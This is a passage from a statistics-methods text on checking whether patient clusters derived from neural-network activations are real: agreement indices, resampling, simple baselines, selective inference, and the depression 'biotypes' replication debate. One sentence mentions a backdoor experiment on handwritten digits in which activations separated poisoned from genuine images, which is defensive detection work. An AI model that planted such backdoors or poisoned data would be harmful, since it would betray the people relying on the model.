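$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\tfrac12\Big[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\Big]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

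Here $n$ is the number of patients, $a_i$ is the size of group $i$ in the first grouping, $b_j$ is the size of group $j$ in the second, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of patients in both of those groups. There are $\binom{n}{2}$ possible pairs of patients. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

The eight evenly spaced patients from the earlier example can split into two groups of four, or into five and three if the algorithm breaks ties differently. Although only one patient changes group, the indices differ widely. The Jaccard index is 0.80 for the milder group and 0.75 for the more severe one, and the Rand index is 0.75, but the adjusted Rand index is 0.49. The same result can therefore pass a cut-off such as 0.6 on one index and fail it on another.

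Several kinds of change are worth testing:

- **Patients.** Leave out a random fifth of the patients, repeat the analysis and compare the groups of those who remain. Leaving out a fifth of the images is too mild a test, because 96% of people with two images would still have at least one in the data.
- **Training.** Retrain the network from a new random start, choose the neurons again and compare the groups of patients. LAVA's researchers could make a partial check without any retraining, by building a separate tree from each of their five models.
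- **Settings.** Change the layer, the scaling, the number of neurons or the linkage. It is best to choose the main analysis in advance, because with enough combinations, some will agree by luck.

Repeating only the final clustering step can make groups seem more reliable than they are. Mezghiche (2025), in *Rare Genomic Subtype Discovery from RNA-seq via Autoencoder Embeddings and Stability-Aware Clustering*, looked for rare types of kidney cancer in the gene activity of 146 tumours. He trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, and applied k-means to the compressed data. He searched for groups with less than 10% of the patients and an average Jaccard index of at least 0.60 over 20 runs.

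One group of ten patients scored 0.787, meaning about nine of the ten typically returned to the group when k-means was rerun. The runs differed only in k-means's starting centres. The patients and the trained autoencoder stayed the same, so the score does not show whether the group would reappear if either changed. Ward linkage has no random start, so with fixed tie-breaking, any group it found would get a perfect score on the same test.

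Mezghiche also tried every number of clusters from two to ten, and four of the resulting 54 clusters met both conditions. The average silhouette was only 0.129 for the chosen five-cluster solution and 0.140 for the highest-scoring one, so none of the solutions had well-separated clusters.

Mezghiche's analysis of 801 tumours from five cancers shows that a cluster can be almost perfectly stable and still be uninteresting. With six clusters, every cluster had a Jaccard index of at least 0.994, and two were small enough to count as rare. One contained 78 colon tumours and one lung tumour, so it was just colon cancer. The other contained 60 breast tumours, four lung tumours and one kidney tumour, while the remaining 240 breast tumours formed their own cluster. Mezghiche describes both rare clusters as leftover parts of known tumour types. The 60 breast tumours might match a known molecular subtype,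 but we can't determine that from the stability score.

Clustering can also split a smooth continuum in the same place every time, especially if the continuum is much longer in one direction than in the others. The analyst can therefore also measure stability in the artificial data from the null simulation. Groups found in the real data should be more stable than groups found in the artificial data.

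Unstable groups are harder to interpret when they are small. *Clustering and disease subtyping in Neuroscience, toward better methodological adaptations* gives the example of 100 patients with three subtypes, one of which has only six members. If we use 70 patients for discovery and 30 for testing, the rare subtype has about four members in the discovery set and two in the test set, and a larger cluster may absorb them. Poulakis and Westman therefore advise against dividing a dataset when the aim is to reveal variety among patients. A rare group may be real even if it doesn't reappear in a small subset, but we would need more patients to show that it exists.

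### Simpler ways to get the same groups

Stable groups may have little to do with what the network learned about the disease. The analyst can check this by clustering the same patients in simpler ways and comparing the groupings with the adjusted Rand index.

The most obvious comparison is to cluster the raw inputs as well. For a retinal study, these would be the pixels of the vessel maps, perhaps reduced to a few principal components. If pixels and activations give the same groups, the network is unnecessary. In the backdoor experiment on handwritten digits, activations separated poisoned from genuine images far better than raw pixels did, so the network clearly helped.

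Comparing the groups with a simple measurement can be an even tougher test. We could rank LAVA's patients by vessel density and cut the ranking into groups of the same sizes as those in the tree. Close agreement between the two groupings would mean the activations mostly reproduce vessel density. The groups could still be medically useful, but a doctor could use the density itself, which is easier to measure and explain. A similar comparison with age or image quality would help detect confounders.

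The last comparison is with an untrained network, because even random weights preserve some information about the input. For a network like LAVA's, which starts from pre-trained weights, those starting weights are worth testing too. If they already produce the same groups, training on Alzheimer's diagnoses did not create those groups.

The agreement between networks retrained on the same diagnoses gives a rough ceiling for these comparisons. If two such networks agree with an index of only 0.5, and a trained and an untrained network also agree at 0.5, the untrained network reproduces the groups as well as a second trained one does.

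### Testing groups on the data that formed them

Once the groups have passed these checks, the analyst may want to test how they differ. Standard tests for comparing averages, such as the t-test, are invalid if they use the same data that formed the groups, a mistake known as double dipping.

A simple example shows how large the error can be. Draw 100 numbers from one bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and split them at the mean. The two halves average about −0.8 and 0.8, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.6. The t statistic is

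$$t=\frac{1.6}{0.6\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}}}\approx 13$$

The draws contain no real groups, yet $t$ is 13, where a value above about 2 normally counts as significant. A $t$ of 13 corresponds to a p-value far below one in a billion. The t-test assumes that we chose the groups without looking at the numbers, but we put all the high numbers in one group. More data make the problem worse, and with 400 draws $t$ would be about 26.

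Mezghiche searched for marker genes by comparing 2,000 genes between the ten unusual kidney tumours and the other 136. The smallest p-value was about $6 \times 10^{-31}$, but the same genes had determined which tumours were in the group of ten, so very small p-values could arise without a subtype.

Finding clusters in one half of the patients and testing the difference between them only in the other half does not necessarily make the test fair. Each patient in the second half must first be assigned to the most similar cluster, and Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) point out in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that this assignment uses the same activations we are about to test. In the bell-curve example, cutting a fresh sample at the old mean would again give a $t$ of about 13.

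The problem disappears if we test a measure that played no part in forming or choosing the groups. LAVA's memory scores might be such a measure. An analyst could shuffle the scores among the patients, keeping all images of one person together, and count how often the groups differ at least as much with shuffled scores as with the real ones. If the scores were used to choose the clustering algorithm, the analyst would have to repeat that choice after each shuffle.

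Even a valid test of this kind cannot show that patients form separate groups. Suppose patients instead lie along a continuum, and memory has a correlation of 0.3 with position on it. If we split 100 patients into two halves by position, the halves will typically differ in memory by about 0.5 standard deviations, with a $t$ of about 2.5, and this real difference comes from the continuum.

### Correcting for the clustering

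Selective inference tests for a difference between groups using the same data that formed them. It compares the observed difference only with those that could occur by chance in datasets that produce the same clusters.

Gao and colleagues worked this out for hierarchical clustering, including Ward linkage. They treat each patient's activation vector as a true average plus Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. The hypothesis to test is that two clusters have the same true average. In theory, we slide the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their centres, leave everyone else in place, and run the clustering again at each distance $\phi$. Let $S$ be the set of distances at which the same two clusters return. If $d$ is the observed distance, then

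$$p=\Pr\big(\phi\ge d \;\big|\; \phi\in S\big)$$

If $\phi$ were not restricted to $S$, it would follow the usual distribution of the distance between the averages of two random groups. For Ward linkage, Gao and colleagues show how to find $S$ exactly from a set of quadratic inequalities, without rerunning the clustering at every distance.

In the bell-curve example, the halves are 1.6 apart and the standard error of that distance is 0.2, so an ordinary test treats the difference as 8 standard errors. But if we push the halves together by as little as 0.025, someone near the middle will typically cross the cut and the groups will change. To produce the same groups, the distance therefore has to be at least about 1.575, or 7.875 standard errors. Given that minimum, the probability of reaching 8 standard errors or more, which is the p-value, is about 0.37, so the difference is unremarkable.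 If there were a wide gap between the halves, we could push them much closer together without changing the groups, and the p-value could be tiny.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on gene activity in 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell. Ward linkage divided them into clusters of 64, 428 and 108 cells. An ordinary test gave p-values below $10^{-307}$ for all three pairs of clusters, while the selective test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. In a second dataset with three cell types, Ward linkage recovered the types almost perfectly, and every selective p-value was below $10^{-27}$.

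A large selective p-value does not show that two groups are the same. On penguin measurements, the test gave large p-values for three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked clearly distinct on a plot. The distances between these clusters were close to the smallest at which the clustering algorithm would still produce them, and the test has little power in that situation.

The meaning of a small p-value depends on what counts as noise. In the bell-curve example, $\sigma = 1$ included all the ordinary variation among patients. If we instead set $\sigma$ to 0.1, the variation between repeat photographs of one person, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the selective p-value for the same halves falls to about $10^{-43}$. The test would then correctly find that the halves differ by more than photographic noise, but this is also true of the halves of a continuum. A test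 for separate groups needs a $\sigma$ that includes the variation we would expect among patients of a single kind.

That noise is hard to estimate. Gao and colleagues could use 9,303 other memory T cells, but LAVA has no spare patients for this. Overestimating $\sigma$ keeps the test valid for large samples but makes it less sensitive. The method also treats the rows as independent, so images of the same person would have to be combined.

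Selective inference can also test one measurement at a time. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) gives an exact method for hierarchical clustering and k-means. In *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026), Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues extended this approach to clusters formed from a neural network's activations.

Their test compares the average of one input feature, such as the activity of a gene, between two clusters. If $T$ is the difference and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of differences for which the whole procedure would return the same clusters, then when the true averages are equal,

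$$T \sim \mathcal{TN}(0,\,s^2,\,\mathcal{Z})$$

This is a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ restricted to the values in $\mathcal{Z}$. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one.

The difficult part is finding $\mathcal{Z}$, because changing the difference changes the input, which changes the activations and possibly the clusters. But as long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value, the activations change linearly with the difference. Within each range of differences where this holds, comparing a patient's distances to two cluster centres means solving a quadratic inequality. Mizui and colleagues go through these ranges one by one and combine all those that give the original clusters.

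In simulations without groups, the ordinary test exceeded its 5% error rate and the corrected one did not. They also applied both tests to real gene activity. The table shows how many genes differed significantly between two clusters, with a range where there were several pairs:

| Data | Genes tested | Ordinary test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of immune cell, three clusters | 1,000 | 426–717 | 34–99 |
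| Three types of immune cell, three clusters | 1,000 | 452–732 | 279–699 |
| Low-risk childhood nerve tumours, two clusters | 100 | 31 | 22 |
| Low-risk childhood nerve tumours, four clusters | 100 | 10–37 | 0–6 |

When the data contained only one cell type, most of the apparent differences between clusters disappeared. The 34 to 99 genes out of 1,000 that still differed are weak evidence, because about 50 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Far more differences remained when the clusters matched real cell types. The tumour results come from 100 patients, about the size of a small medical study, and dividing them into four clusters left hardly any genes that differed.

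The correction requires a network that did not train on the data being clustered. If a network has trained on the same patients, their data have also shaped its weights, and the calculation of $\mathcal{Z}$ leaves that influence out. Mizui and colleagues met this requirement by training on separate cells or tumours. LAVA does not meet it, because it clustered images its models had trained on. The LAVA researchers also chose seven groups by judgement, which would be difficult to express as an inequality.

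VGG-16 would not prevent the use of this test, because its activations are also piecewise linear. The theory allows other clustering methods in principle, although Mizui and colleagues worked out the details only for k-means. A researcher could train the classifier on one set of patients, fix every choice and then cluster another set. But the test would still compare input features, and a single pixel of a vessel map is neither medically interesting nor close to Gaussian.

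### Outcomes in new patients

Even real and repeatable groups may have no medical value. The strongest check is to test whether they predict something the analysis did not use, such as response to treatment, in patients from another cohort.

*Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* distinguishes two ways to use a new cohort. The analyst can cluster the new patients from scratch, which tests whether the same structure appears again, or assign them to the original groups, which tests whether those groups are useful in practice. For the second test, the analyst should fix the network, the neurons and the assignment rule before seeing any outcomes.

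The best-known example is a study of depression that used brain scans instead of a classifier's activations. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to measure how strongly the activity of each pair of 258 brain regions was correlated. This gave 33,154 connections per person. They then used canonical correlation analysis in 220 patients to look for combinations of connections that matched combinations of 17 symptoms.

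This gave each patient two scores, one related to loss of pleasure and the other to anxiety. Hierarchical clustering on these scores produced four groups, which the researchers called biotypes. Three of the four did not differ significantly in overall severity, so severity alone did not explain the grouping. The biotypes predicted how well 154 patients responded to transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic pulses to the brain.

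Response to treatment is the most valuable part of this evidence. Differences in symptoms between the biotypes are less surprising because the researchers had used symptoms to choose the connections, but they also found similar symptom profiles in patients they had left out of the clustering.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, applied the procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. At first, the results looked equally impressive, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 for the two pairs of brain and symptom scores and p-values below 0.0001 on the standard significance test.

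But that test left out an earlier step, in which the researchers had selected 150 of 37,675 connections because they correlated with symptoms in the same patients. When Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptoms between patients and repeated the whole procedure, including the selection, correlations this high were common (p = 0.64 and 0.99). In patients left out of the fitting, the average correlations were 0.07 and −0.07. LAVA's selection of neurons needs the same kind of test.

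The evidence for the clusters was also weak. The Calinski-Harabasz index and the silhouette were both highest for three groups, but neither value was unusually high compared with artificial data from a single Gaussian cloud (p = 0.45 and 0.19). Leaving out one patient and repeating the whole procedure noticeably changed the patients' scores and therefore the groups. Drysdale and colleagues had reported stable clusters, but according to Dinga and colleagues, Drysdale's team had resampled the patients only after selecting the connections and calculating the scores.

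This does not refute the original biotypes. The Dutch patients were less severely ill, some had anxiety without depression, and they rated their own symptoms, whereas clinicians had rated those of the original patients. Dinga and colleagues did not test the response to magnetic stimulation, and they acknowledge that their study is not a direct replication. Their study still shows that the procedure can produce convincing correlations and clusters when there is no detectable relationship or grouping, so the original study should have run a null test on its clusters.

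Dinga and colleagues also argue that the two scores could be useful without the biotypes. If the chance of responding to treatment changes smoothly with the scores, dividing patients into groups creates artificial jumps in the predicted chance. In their example, it might be 80% for a patient just on one side of a boundary and 20% for a very similar patient on the other side.

The same reasoning leads to a stricter test for groups of activations. The analyst first predicts the outcome from continuous scores, such as the first few principal components of the activations, and then adds group membership as a predictor. If the groups do not improve prediction in new patients, the continuous scores are enough.

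Later work has focused more on treatment. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* compared how groups of patients responded to three antidepressants and a behavioural treatment. One group did better than the others on the behavioural treatment, another did worse on it, and a third responded better to the antidepressant venlafaxine. The researchers urge caution because the study was the first of its kind.

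This check is difficult in small studies. With 30 patients in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. LAVA had 61 patients, just enough for two groups of that size but not for four.

| Check | What passing it makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Null simulation on patients alone | One bell-shaped cloud cut at an arbitrary point | A continuum of another shape, or groups caused by a confounder |
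| New samples of patients, retrained networks and other settings | Groups that depend on a few people or one training run | A stable cut through a continuum, or a stable technical difference |
| Raw inputs, simple measurements and untrained networks | Groups that these simpler methods also find | Learned differences unrelated to the course of the disease |
| Selective inference with an independently trained network | A difference created by the clustering itself | A real difference between two parts of a continuum |
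| Unused outcomes in another cohort | Groups with no predictive value outside the original data | A continuous score that predicts equally well |
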